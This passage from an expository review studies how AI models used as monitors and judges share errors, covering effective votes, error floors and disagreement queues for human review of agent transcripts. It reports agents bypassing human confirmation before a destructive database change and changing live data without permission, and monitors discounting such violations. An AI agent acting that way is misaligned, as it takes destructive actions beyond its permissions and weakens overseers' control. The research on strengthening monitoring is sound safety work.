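The highest correlations come from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions that had already resolved. The correlations between the errors of each pair of models were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82. Spiro concludes that the three act like a single forecaster with some noise.

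These numbers are much weaker evidence than they seem. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so both models' errors on a question include the same outcome. Suppose half the questions resolve yes, and two forecasters each pick probabilities uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.75 even though their forecasts are unrelated.

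Computing the correlation separately for questions that resolved "yes" and those that resolved "no" would remove this problem, just as computing phi separately for harmful and harmless cases does for monitors. All three models in Spiro's data overestimated the chance of "yes", by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points, which is a better sign of shared error. Some questions had probably appeared with their answers in the models' training data, but leaving those out barely changed the correlations.

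A third dataset in the study by Kim and colleagues has a similar weakness. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and each model's error was its rating minus a person's rating. The models' errors had an average correlation of about 0.65 with each other, but any mistake in the person's rating becomes part of every model's error.

### Newer models

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models current in mid-2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table gives the average phi between pairs of models, computed from which questions each got wrong.

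| | Same company | Different companies |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of easier benchmarks | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder benchmark | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Choosing models from different companies reduced the overlap only slightly. With a phi of about 0.4, the three-judge formula gave an estimate only about half the monitors' true error rate. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) found similar correlations, from 0.38 to 0.65, among five models on 500 calculation problems.

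In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the company behind each model was an even worse guide to which models made similar errors. The larger of two Qwen models made errors more similar to those of Google's Gemma than to those of the smaller Qwen model. The study compared only a few models, so this may not be typical, but it shows that using models from different companies doesn't guarantee that their errors will differ.

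Chen also found that all 67 models in a larger pool failed on the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%) from MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. Statistical models fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 would fail together on only 2.1% to 2.3% of problems. Pairwise correlations can't determine how often a whole group fails together, because two groups can have the same overlap between every pair but different rates of joint failure.

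The question format greatly affected how often all the models failed together. On 79 graduate-level science questions, at least one model always chose the right option. When Chen removed the options, every model failed on 10 of them. Multiple choice can hide a lack of knowledge in a large pool, because even if 20 models guess among four options, the chance that all of them miss is only 0.3%. However, a panel of five language models graded the free answers, so grading mistakes may have contributed to the failures.

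Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, propose a way to estimate which models' errors overlap least from ordinary text, without first collecting questions and answers. They had 38 models respond to 100 open-ended prompts and ran the responses through a file compressor. Two texts with similar patterns compress better together than two unrelated ones, so the size of the combined file indicates how similarly two models write. Tieman and Markou also adjusted for how often each character appears, because only the order of the text proved useful.

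They then compared the models' wrong answers on ten benchmarks, adjusting for wrong answers that most models tend to choose. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, overlap averaged 0.17 for the pairs that wrote most similarly and 0.09 for those that wrote least similarly. Similarity in meaning made almost no difference to the overlap.

The test could help someone shortlist monitors, but it is far from precise. After adjustment for accuracy and similarity in meaning, the rank correlation between how differently models write and how much their errors overlap was only −0.22. Tieman and Markou also have not tested whether choosing models this way makes a panel more accurate.

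### Faulty answer keys

Some apparent overlap comes from mistakes in the answer key. When the key is wrong, accurate models all give the same correct answer and are all marked wrong. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), models that answer questions about images agreed on an answer that differed from the key on 134 of 1,500 questions. When both models in a pair were wrong by the key, they gave the same answer 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% when the researchers shuffled the questions.

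Faulty answer keys in benchmarks could also help explain why Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found that overlap rises with accuracy. Suppose the key is wrong on 5% of yes-or-no questions, and two models make independent mistakes. If each model is actually wrong on 30% of questions, phi computed from the key is only about 0.03. If each is actually wrong on 5%, phi is about 0.45, because questions with a faulty key make up half of each model's apparent errors.

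The effect can be large for strong models. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed on every attempt. On three benchmarks, they attributed 148 of 152 cases to a faulty question, answer key or grader, and the other four to the model. In many cases, the model had given a correct formula that an automatic grader didn't recognise because it was in a different form. Multiple-choice tests avoid that problem, but their answer keys can still be wrong.

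Some of the 17 maths problems that every model failed in Chen's results may also be false failures, where the automatic grader rejected correct answers. Even the best of the 67 models scored only 83.6% on MATH-500.

Researchers can use the pattern of models' answers to find faulty answer keys. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that 81% of the questions it flagged this way were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. But even when every model disagrees with the key, the key may still be right. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports a hand check of three suspicious science questions, which found independent evidence that the key was wrong for only one. Another question was ambiguous, and the third listed a wrong option twice.

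Real shared errors remain after such checks. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were all marked wrong on 6 of 198 science questions. Two were grading mistakes. On the other four, the models followed the same convention or left out the same detail. On one question, all four models gave an energy per mole, while the answer key gave it per gram. Monitors might similarly share an assumption about what counts as harmful, and all be wrong when a company defines harm differently.

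### Does shared training explain the rest?

The regression by Kim and colleagues can't show whether shared training explains the overlap, because company and architecture are only proxies for training data. A company probably reuses much of its data from one model to the next. Many models with the same architecture on Hugging Face are adaptations of a single base model, so they also share what that model learned. Two such models may make the same mistakes because of their design, their data or both.

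Goel and colleagues looked briefly at some possible reasons why overlap rises with accuracy. Overlap was only slightly higher on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty doesn't explain the rise. Jo and colleagues found that difficulty accounted for most of the overlap itself, though not necessarily its rise with accuracy, and their result depends on which models they included. Goel and colleagues also found that using a different architecture, Mamba, may not be enough to make models' errors more varied. The rise with accuracy was stronger among models fine-tuned to follow instructions. Similar fine-tuning could therefore add to the overlap, but these comparisons didn't isolate its effect.

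Shared web text is a plausible explanation for the overlap, but the evidence is indirect. Spiro compared the biases of models and human forecasters by topic. For questions that resolved before the release of ChatGPT, the two had a correlation of 0.87, which Spiro takes as a sign that the models absorbed human biases from their training text. But this correlation rests on only five topics, and for questions that resolved after the release it was −0.28. The comparison also doesn't show whether two models would differ more if they had learned from different text.

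There is better evidence that training on another model's outputs makes models more alike, at least in style. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned two base models, one from Meta and one from Google, on the same dialogues written by ChatGPT. Before the fine-tuning, a program could tell the two models' responses apart 96.5% of the time. Afterward, it could do so only 59.8% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The experiment didn't measure whether the models also began to make the same mistakes.

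Experiments with image models suggest that training data affects how much errors overlap, but they don't show how large the effect is. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) found that image models could make uncorrelated errors if they learned from different datasets and with different training objectives. Because both changed together, the effect of the data can't be isolated. Jiang and Baek's image networks, described earlier, come closer to a controlled test. Networks trained on separate data disagreed somewhat more often than networks trained on the same data, though their error rates were almost the same. But the separate data came from the same collection of photographs, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of using a truly different source.

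No published experiment appears to have trained language models that differ only in their data and compared how much their errors overlap. The necessary models already exist. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes DataDecide, a collection that includes one group of models trained on the C4 dataset and another trained on the Dolma dataset. Within each group, the models differ only in the random choices made during training.

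Researchers could give all of these models the same questions, with a carefully checked answer key, and compute phi for every pair. If shared data causes much of the overlap, phi should be clearly higher for two models trained on C4 than for one trained on C4 and one trained on Dolma. If the values are similar, the questions or the common training method would be more likely causes. But C4 and Dolma may contain much of the same web text, so a small difference wouldn't rule out shared data as a cause.

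## How many independent opinions does a panel of models contain?

Nine monitors passing a case can be much stronger evidence than one monitor passing it, but how much stronger depends on how much their errors overlap. Researchers often express this overlap as an effective number of votes, the number of independent judges that would provide as much information as the panel.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

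The usual argument for large panels comes from a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group decides a yes-or-no question by majority vote, each member is right with the same probability, and their errors are independent. If that probability is above one-half, a larger group is more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows. If the probability is below one-half, a larger group is more likely to be wrong.

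If judges err independently and each is right 68% of the time, a majority vote among three is right 76% of the time, among nine 87%, and among 101 over 99.9%. The vote among nine is wrong only if at least five judges err on the same question, which is uncommon when their errors are independent. If the judges always err together, the vote among nine is right 68% of the time, the same as a single judge.

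Independence also makes a unanimous verdict very strong evidence. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that a majority is right once the votes are in:

probability that the majority is right = 1 ÷ (1 + [(1 − p) ÷ p]^d)

Here p is each judge's accuracy and d is the majority's margin in votes. If p is 68%, a 5–4 verdict is right 68% of the time, the same as a single judge, and a 9–0 verdict is right 99.9% of the time.

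Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence premise of Condorcet's jury theorem "notoriously violated". They prove a version with weaker premises, in which large groups do better than small ones but can still be wrong.

### The effective number of votes

Suppose k judges each have an error rate of e. On average, a share e of the panel is wrong about a question, but that share varies from one question to the next. Its variance is

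e × (1 − e) × [1 + (k − 1) × mean phi] ÷ k

where mean phi is the average over all pairs of judges. For n independent judges, the variance is e × (1 − e) ÷ n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

effective number of votes = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × mean phi]

Nine judges count as nine votes if mean phi is 0 and as one vote if it is 1. If mean phi is 0.39, they count as 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. At the same mean phi, five judges count as 1.95 votes and 32 count as 2.44. Adding more such judges never raises the total above 1 ÷ mean phi, which is about 2.6 here.

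The effective number of votes measures how much the models' judgments overlap, not how accurate they are. Hossain and colleagues compared several panels on the same 400 pairs of chatbot responses. Ten judgments from small open models counted as 3.75 independent votes, but their majority picked the better response 60% of the time. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 counted as 1.41 independent votes, and their majority was right 93% of the time.

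A company that wants to know whether its monitors miss the same harmful cases should compute the number, like phi, on harmful cases alone.

### Nine judges worth about two

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main tests used 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the model reads a text and a statement, then decides whether the text implies the statement, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the model picks the more plausible of two explanations for a sequence of events. One hundred people labeled each of these items, and the most common label counts as correct. In a fourth test, RewardBench, the model picks the better of two chatbot responses, and its choice is checked against RewardBench's own answer key.

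To estimate how well independent judges would do, Kohli measured how often each model chose each label, given the correct label. Kohli then simulated each model's votes independently at those rates.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Simulated independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
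| Mean phi | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Effective votes | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

The panel fell 7 to 22 percentage points short of the simulated judges. It beat the best single judge only on MNLI, by 0.2 points, which could easily be chance.

All nine models gave the same label on 319 MNLI items, and they were right on 290 of those, or 90.9%. Kohli's simulation predicts that unanimous verdicts would almost never be wrong. Agreement among all nine models was only about as reliable as agreement between two independent judges. If two such judges are each right 68% of the time, about the average for these models, and their mistakes are evenly split between the two wrong labels, they are right 90% of the time when they agree.

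Changing the prompt's wording, the order of the labels or the randomness of the models' answers left the MNLI figure between 2.15 and 2.18 votes. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Keeping only the best model from each family lowered it to 1.93, because the best models tended to fail on the same items. Larger and newer panels do little better on these datasets. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* found that 32 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, were worth between 2.0 and 2.2 votes.

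Kohli also tried to improve the panel's accuracy by combining the votes differently. The Dawid–Skene algorithm and weighting judges by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the simulated judges. The 11% came from AlphaNLI, where Dawid–Skene raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%. A method that also used the correlations between judges closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench, but Kohli considers it unstable because it made the panel less accurate on AlphaNLI.

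These results don't establish a general limit on how accurate weighted votes can be, although Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent view from about 2.2 votes. For example, giving all the weight to the best judge closes 46% of the gap on SNLI, though finding that judge requires correct answers. On other tasks, the Ising models described earlier also outperformed weights that assume independence.

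### When the "errors" are defensible

On the three language datasets, Kohli counts a judge as wrong whenever its answer differs from the most common human label. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected those labels for *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, a study of disagreement. For MNLI and SNLI, they chose items on which only three of five earlier annotators had agreed.

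One SNLI text describes a person gliding at sunrise, attached to a huge parachute. Fifty people said the text implies that the person is falling to safety, and fifty said it doesn't settle whether that's true. Both readings are defensible, but only one can be labeled correct. If all nine models choose the other, the calculation counts nine shared errors.

Kohli's sample contains many disputed items. At least 80% of people agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI items. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, and 36 of those came from the third of the sample that people disagreed about most. On average, 35% of people gave the panel's "wrong" answer.

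The simulation tries to adjust for difficulty by dividing the items into three groups according to how much people disagreed. Within each group, it treats items with the same correct label as equally hard. This doesn't account for a reading that all the models share. Suppose people split 55 to 45 between two labels on every item in a group, and all nine models always choose the label that fits the literal reading. If the majority of people chose that label on 70% of the items, each model scores 70%, and so does the panel. The simulation would predict 90% for a panel of nine independent judges with that accuracy. The gap would look like a serious problem with shared errors, even though the models had only applied one defensible reading consistently.

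Grouping items by difficulty explained 6.8% of the MNLI gap with three groups and 13.5% with ten. Finer groups might explain more, but they would still reflect how much people disagree, not which reading the models prefer. Jo and colleagues' result, described earlier, is a further obstacle, because a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain any pattern of joint errors. Kohli's 22-point gap therefore does not reliably measure how much accuracy the panel loses to shared mistakes.

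But disputed items don't fully explain the low number of votes. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes. The figure on RewardBench, which doesn't rely on these human labels, was 1.99. Some of the RewardBench overlap could come from faulty labels, as on the benchmarks discussed earlier.

Kohli also compared the models with people. Panels of ten simulated annotators were worth 5.8 votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI, roughly twice as many as the nine models. Kohli takes this as a sign that the problem is specific to language models, but the comparison favours people in three ways:

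- The human majority defines the correct label, so a mistake that most people share doesn't count as an error.
- Kohli drew each simulated annotator's labels at random from everyone's answers. This removes any habits that two real people might share across items, such as reading statements very literally.
- People also make careless mistakes, which lower the correlation between their errors without adding any insight.

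*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* measures how closely the spread of the models' votes matches the spread of human opinion, then calculates how many randomly chosen people would match it equally well. This avoids choosing one correct label. The 32 models were equivalent to 2.3 people on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. But a panel scores lower on this measure when its models agree on a disputed item, even if they choose the most popular label. If people split 60 to 40, a panel that unanimously chooses the majority label is equivalent to only 1.5 people.

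### The error floor for correlated panels

Condorcet's theorem implies that a large enough panel of independent judges will almost never be wrong. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) prove in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* that this conclusion fails under a standard model of correlated errors.

In the model, each question has a hidden score that affects every judge, and each judge adds random noise of its own. The hidden scores and the noise are normally distributed. A judge errs if its combined score falls below a threshold, set so that each judge has an error rate of e. The correlation between two judges' combined scores is ρ.

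On any one question, the judges' remaining noise is independent, so a very large panel averages it out. The shared score stays the same however many judges there are. If it is low enough that each judge is more likely than not to err, the majority will almost certainly be wrong. The panel's error rate therefore falls only as far as the share of questions with such low scores:

error floor = Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) ÷ √ρ)

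where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Turkmen and colleagues found an average ρ of 0.55 among 12 language models on medical questions. If each judge is wrong 20% of the time, the floor at that correlation is about 13%. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) derives the same formula and measured correlations from about 0.24 to 0.85 between open models from different families. For judges with a 20% error rate, that range puts the floor anywhere from 4% to 18%.

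The ρ in this formula is the correlation between the judges' hidden scores, which is usually higher than phi, the correlation between their errors. Kohli's judges had an average error rate of 32% on MNLI and a mean phi of 0.39, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.59. With these values, the formula gives a floor of about 28%. The panel of nine was wrong on 28% of items, so adding more judges of the same kind would probably hardly reduce its error rate. This comparison is rough, because the formula is for yes-or-no questions and MNLI has three labels.

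The floor also depends on Turkmen and colleagues' assumptions that both answers are equally common and that judges err in the same way on each. These assumptions may not hold for monitors. In the earlier example of a very large panel, shared misses drew fewer flags than harmless cases did, so a rule that used this pattern could avoid the floor.

### Better than the average judge, but not the best

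Earlier research was more favourable to panels. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) had three small models grade answers to factual questions and compared their majority vote with the grades given by GPT-4, a much larger and more expensive model. The table shows agreement with human graders, adjusted for chance, on three sets of questions.

| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
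|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |
| Average member | 0.736 | 0.885 | 0.840 |
| Best member | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |

Verga and colleagues report each panel member's score, although Kohli explains the two studies' different conclusions by saying that Verga and colleagues compared the panel with the average judge. Their panel clearly beat the average member, but it beat the best member only narrowly on two datasets and lost to it on the third. Kohli's MNLI results are similar. The average judge scored 68%, the panel 72.0% and the best judge 71.8%.

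A majority vote usually beats the average judge because it removes mistakes that only a few members make. To beat the best judge, the vote must correct that judge's mistakes more often than it overrules that judge's correct verdicts. This is easier when the members are about equally good, as the three small models were. On SNLI, one of Kohli's judges was much better than the panel, and the others often outvoted it when it was right.

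*Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) found that a majority vote beat the best member in only 10% of three-model panels. That figure is somewhat too low, because the researchers chose the best member using the same questions they used to score the panel, which favours models that were lucky on those questions. A panel with few effective votes can still beat its best member. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of models and prompts were worth only about 2.6 effective votes, but the panel outperformed every individual judge.

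Choosing the members carefully can help a little. Turkmen and colleagues prove that if errors were independent, the best panel of a given size would contain the most accurate models. When errors are correlated, a slightly weaker model that fails on different questions may be more useful. They select for such models using questions with known answers. On new medical questions, a panel of five chosen this way was wrong 16.3% of the time, compared with 17.0% for a panel of the five most accurate models and about 17% for the best single model, GPT-5-chat.

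## Can disagreement reveal kinds of failure that nobody had named?

Every conflict between two monitors contains an error, so reviewing conflicts may reveal kinds of failure that no test covers. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run two or more monitors on the same cases.
2. Collect every case on which their verdicts conflict.
3. Have people review those cases and decide which verdict was right.
4. Group the confirmed errors by cause.
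5. Add a test or a rule for each group.

Apollo Research's comparison of models as monitors of coding agents suggests what the groups might look like. Claude models often noticed a violation but discounted it when the agent was doing local or internal development work. Gemini 3.5 Flash often scored how well the agent had completed its task instead of looking for violations. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes passed an action, such as bypassing a human confirmation before a destructive database change, because nobody had explicitly forbidden it. A company that found the first habit could write test sessions in which an agent damages an internal system, and instruct its monitor not to discount such damage.

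Some evidence suggests that the last step helps. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes a tool that maps agents' actions and shows which ones distinguish one group of agents from another, such as a new model from an older one. In one case study, researchers used the tool to find misbehaviour and added examples of it to monitors' prompts, which raised the weaker monitors' AUC by up to 6.5 percentage points. AUC is the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

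### Query by committee

Using disagreement to choose what to check goes back to Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992). *Query by Committee* describes an algorithm for learning a rule by asking a teacher few questions. The algorithm trains several programs, the committee, on the teacher's answers so far, then asks for the correct answer to an input on which the committee splits evenly.

The simplest example is a guessing game. A teacher has a secret number between 0 and 1 and says whether each queried number is higher or lower. The answers narrow the secret number down to an interval, and a query outside that interval adds no information. Ten random queries leave an interval that covers 17% of the original range on average, while ten queries that each halve the interval leave 0.1%. A committee of two can approximate halving by picking two numbers from the interval and querying a point between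 them, where the two picks give different answers. Larger committees get closer to exact halving.

This works so well because of assumptions that don't hold for monitors. Each committee member is chosen at random from all the rules that fit the answers so far, and one of those rules is exactly right. If all the rules agree on an input, their answer must be correct, so asking about that input would add no information. But monitors can all agree and still be wrong. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) concludes that two language models can produce a useful queue of conflicts, but that their agreement "cannot close a case".

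Seung and colleagues also point out that as the committee learns, its members disagree less often, so the next disagreement takes longer to find. The search time is inversely proportional to the members' error rate, so it roughly doubles when the error rate halves.

### A case in which conflicts exposed new failures

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, wanted to know whether the leading models of January 2025 could do easy tasks without ever failing. Existing benchmarks couldn't show this because too many of their questions were faulty. The researchers ran the models on questions from 15 benchmarks and read every question on which at least one model's answer differed from the answer key. Excluding one image benchmark, they removed 310 of 3,062 questions as poorly written and corrected the answers to another 26.

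The remaining errors were the models' own, and their written reasoning showed two unexpected patterns. When a question asked which of two events happened second, three models usually named the first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up a number that was already whole. In one problem, it correctly divided 4,422 students by 6 seats per bus to get exactly 737, then answered 738 on the grounds that there can't be a fraction of a bus.

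The researchers had found one instance of each pattern, so they generated more questions of the same form. The three models failed on over 85% of the questions about events. Claude made the rounding mistake 20% of the time when the right answer was a prime number, and less often when the right answer had many divisors. Generating examples could also help with monitors, because a queue may contain only one or two cases of a new failure.

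This study compared models with an answer key that was right most of the time, so comparing two monitors is a weaker starting point. There doesn't yet seem to be a published case of conflicts between two AI monitors exposing a new kind of misbehaviour by an agent. Vendrow and colleagues also note that their count of faulty questions is a minimum, because they never read the questions on which every model agreed with the key.

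### Deciding who is right

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash look for claims in news summaries that the original articles didn't support. Each summary also had a label from earlier human annotators, which served as a third verdict. Two of the researchers then reviewed 141 summaries on which the three verdicts were not unanimous.

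In 57 of these, one model disagreed with both the other model and the human label. The reviewers upheld the lone model's verdict in 29 of the 34 cases where it had flagged the summary, but in only 1 of the 23 where it had passed the summary. A majority vote would have dismissed all 29 of those upheld flags. In the other 84 cases, both models disagreed with the human label, and the reviewers sided with the models 70 times.

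These figures may make the models look better than they are, because the reviewers saw each model's explanation and the phrase it flagged before deciding. A persuasive explanation may lead a reviewer to accept a flag too easily. Companies could reduce this risk by having reviewers judge each case before they see what the monitors wrote. Some conflicts may also have no clear right answer because the policy is vague, just as some joint failures in the programming experiments came from an ambiguous specification.

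Unsupported claims were common in these datasets, appearing in 18% of the summaries in one and 52% in the other, according to the original labels. But when harm is rare, most flags raised by only one monitor will be false alarms.

### What the queue contains

Suppose a company has 100,000 transcripts of agents at work, of which 100 are harmful. It runs two monitors that each miss 10% of harmful transcripts and flag 1% of harmless ones, with independent errors. On average, the results are:

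| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Both monitors flag | 81 | 10 |
| The monitors disagree | 18 | 1,978 |
| Both monitors pass | 1 | 97,912 |

The queue contains 1,996 transcripts, or 2% of the total, and includes 18 of the 19 harmful transcripts that at least one monitor missed. Only one in 111 queued transcripts is harmful, and reviewers would need about 166 hours to read the whole queue at five minutes per transcript.

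The reviewers also need to be very accurate. If they mistake 1% of the harmless transcripts in the queue for harmful ones, they will add about 20 false discoveries to the 18 real ones, and some of the "new kinds of failure" they report may not be failures.

If the company can review only 200 of the conflicts, chosen at random, it will find about two harmful ones. That is rarely enough to see a pattern, so it would help to review the most promising cases first. Apollo Research's results suggest that the size of the disagreement is a poor guide to which those are. In the earlier example, where an agent changed live data without permission, the reference severity was 8 and the monitors' scores ranged from 2 to 7. The scores ranged more widely, from 1 to 8, in a session where an agent saved a website token that was meant to be public, although the reference severity there was only 2.

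A monitor's confidence may not help much either. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) compares how well a conventional classifier and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B spot money laundering. In the sample studied, the two disagreed on 2,556 transactions, of which 469 (18%) were illicit. The language model caught 410 of these that the classifier missed, but most of the other disagreements were false alarms by the language model. The classifier's average risk score was 0.13 where only the language model was right and 0.08 where only the classifier was right. Both averages are far below the classifier's alarm threshold of 0.80, so its scores would have done little to help reviewers tell the two groups apart.

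When faults are more common, a larger share of flagged items turn out to be real faults. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged questions in cybersecurity benchmarks if at least half the models chose the same answer and that answer differed from the key. A language model with access to search then checked 998 of the 1,140 flagged questions and confirmed that the key was wrong for 23.8% of those 998.

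### Fewer conflicts can mean more danger

The company's results change if the monitors tend to miss the same harmful transcripts. Each monitor still misses 10 of the 100, but more of those misses coincide:

| Phi between misses | Harmful transcripts in the queue | Harmful transcripts that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| 0.4 | 10.8 | 4.6 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 8.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 |

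As phi rises, fewer harmful transcripts reach the queue and more escape both monitors. With a phi of 0.4, the queue contains about 11 harmful transcripts instead of 18, and the number that escape both monitors more than quadruples.

The reviewers may not notice this. If false alarms also have a phi of 0.4, the number of harmless transcripts in the queue falls from 1,978 to 1,187. The queue shrinks by 40%, but the share of harmful transcripts in it stays at 0.9%. A company could easily conclude that its monitors had improved, although each one makes as many mistakes as before.

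*Harnessing Disagreement* (McDonnell, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how many errors occur when two models agree in a system that sorts network traffic for security analysts. The models are older kinds of machine learning, not language models. One is a random forest, which combines the votes of hundreds of decision trees, and the other is a nearest-neighbour model, which looks up the five most similar past records. Each model rated 82,332 records as normal or as a low, medium or high threat. An error is dangerous if it rates a record as less severe than it is.

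The random forest was wrong on 19.3% of records and the nearest-neighbour model on 19.7%. Both were wrong on 13.4%, which is 3.5 times the 3.8% expected if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors (phi) was 0.61. The two methods work very differently, but they used the same 30 features and training data, which may be why they failed on many of the same records.

Of all the system's errors, 57.2% occurred when the two models agreed, so analysts who reviewed only conflicts would never see them. McDonnell and colleagues also report that 90.6% of dangerous errors occurred under agreement. That figure is so high partly because the system had already corrected most of the others. When the models disagreed, a rule chose the more severe rating. The effect of the rule is clear from a comparison with simply averaging the two models' probabilities:

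| Dangerous errors | Models agreed | Models disagreed | Share under agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging the models | 1,625 | about 2,330 | 41% |
| Choosing the more severe rating | 1,625 | 168 | 90.6% |

More than half of the dangerous errors occurred when the models disagreed, and the rule removed 93% of these. It removed none of the 1,625 that occurred when the models agreed. To catch some of those, the system also sent a record to an analyst if both models rated it as normal but without much confidence. This added 6.8% of records to the analysts' work. If the analysts had judged all of these records correctly, they would have prevented about 400 dangerous errors, a quarter of those made under agreement.

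McDonnell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse as models improve, and their results are consistent with this but provide little support for it. When they used a larger random forest, accuracy rose from 80.3% to 80.7%. Disagreement fell from 15.3% to 13.8% of records, phi rose from 0.58 to 0.61, and dangerous errors rose from 1.8% to 2.2%. But they also reduced the number of features from 37 to 30, so the larger forest may not have caused all of the change. Results from a similar test on hospital records changed in the same direction, but phi rose only from 0.279 to 0.283, which could easily be chance.

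### Choosing a second monitor

McDonnell and colleagues then tested whether pairing the random forest with a different model would help. They replaced the nearest-neighbour model with a support vector machine, which fits a boundary between the classes. They tried the new pair on the network traffic and on hospital records, where the models predicted whether diabetes patients would soon return to hospital.

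| | Phi with random forest | Disagreement rate | Dangerous errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network: nearest neighbour | 0.61 | 13.8% | 2.2% |
| Network: support vector machine | 0.52 | 23.1% | 1.5% |
| Hospital: nearest neighbour | 0.28 | 45.0% | 13.8% |
| Hospital: support vector machine | 0.70 | 21.4% | 16.9% |

The same substitution helped on one dataset and did harm on the other, so how different two methods seem is not enough to predict whether they will make a good pair. Before choosing a pair, McDonnell and colleagues recommend measuring phi and how often the two methods' disagreements allow the system to replace a wrong rating with a safer one. Both measurements require some cases with known answers.

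More disagreement isn't good in itself, either. On the network traffic, the support vector machine reduced dangerous errors by 0.6 percentage points, but the share of records that the system rated too severely rose from about 18% to 26%. Because the rule always chooses the more severe rating, even a partner that raised alarms at random would prevent some dangerous errors.

### One model's surprise at another's answer

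A yes-or-no verdict hides how close a monitor came to the opposite one. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, use a more graded form of disagreement. One model answers a question, and a second model reads the answer. As it reads, the second model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the text before it. Its surprise at the whole answer is

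surprise = exp(−average of log p)

where p is the probability that it gave to each token of the answer. If it was certain of every token, the surprise is 1. If it gave each token a probability of 1%, the surprise is 100.

For example, Llama-3-8B answered with high confidence that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. Qwen2.5-7B gave "1942" a low probability, which marked the answer as a likely error. Measuring a model's own uncertainty would miss a mistake like this because the model's confidence in its answer is high.

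On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the second model's surprise had an average AUC of 0.73 for identifying wrong answers, while the first model's own uncertainty had an AUC of 0.59. The advantage was smaller on grade-school maths problems (0.62 compared with 0.58). On trivia questions without a supporting text, the first model's own uncertainty did slightly better.

Surprise fails when both models make the same mistake. When Qwen2.5-7B read Mistral-7B's answers to trivia questions, its surprise had an AUC of 0.42, worse than guessing, while Mistral's own uncertainty had an AUC of 0.85 on the same questions. Gorbett and Jana tested only small models, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the second model was always at least as accurate as the first.

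They also tried having the second model answer each question itself and checking whether the two answers matched. On average, this worked better than surprise on every benchmark, although the difference on MMLU was tiny. On the maths problems, the AUC was 0.90, compared with 0.62 for surprise. But it takes more compute because the second model has to write an answer, not just read one. Asking the second model whether the first model's answer was right worked little better than guessing on most benchmarks.

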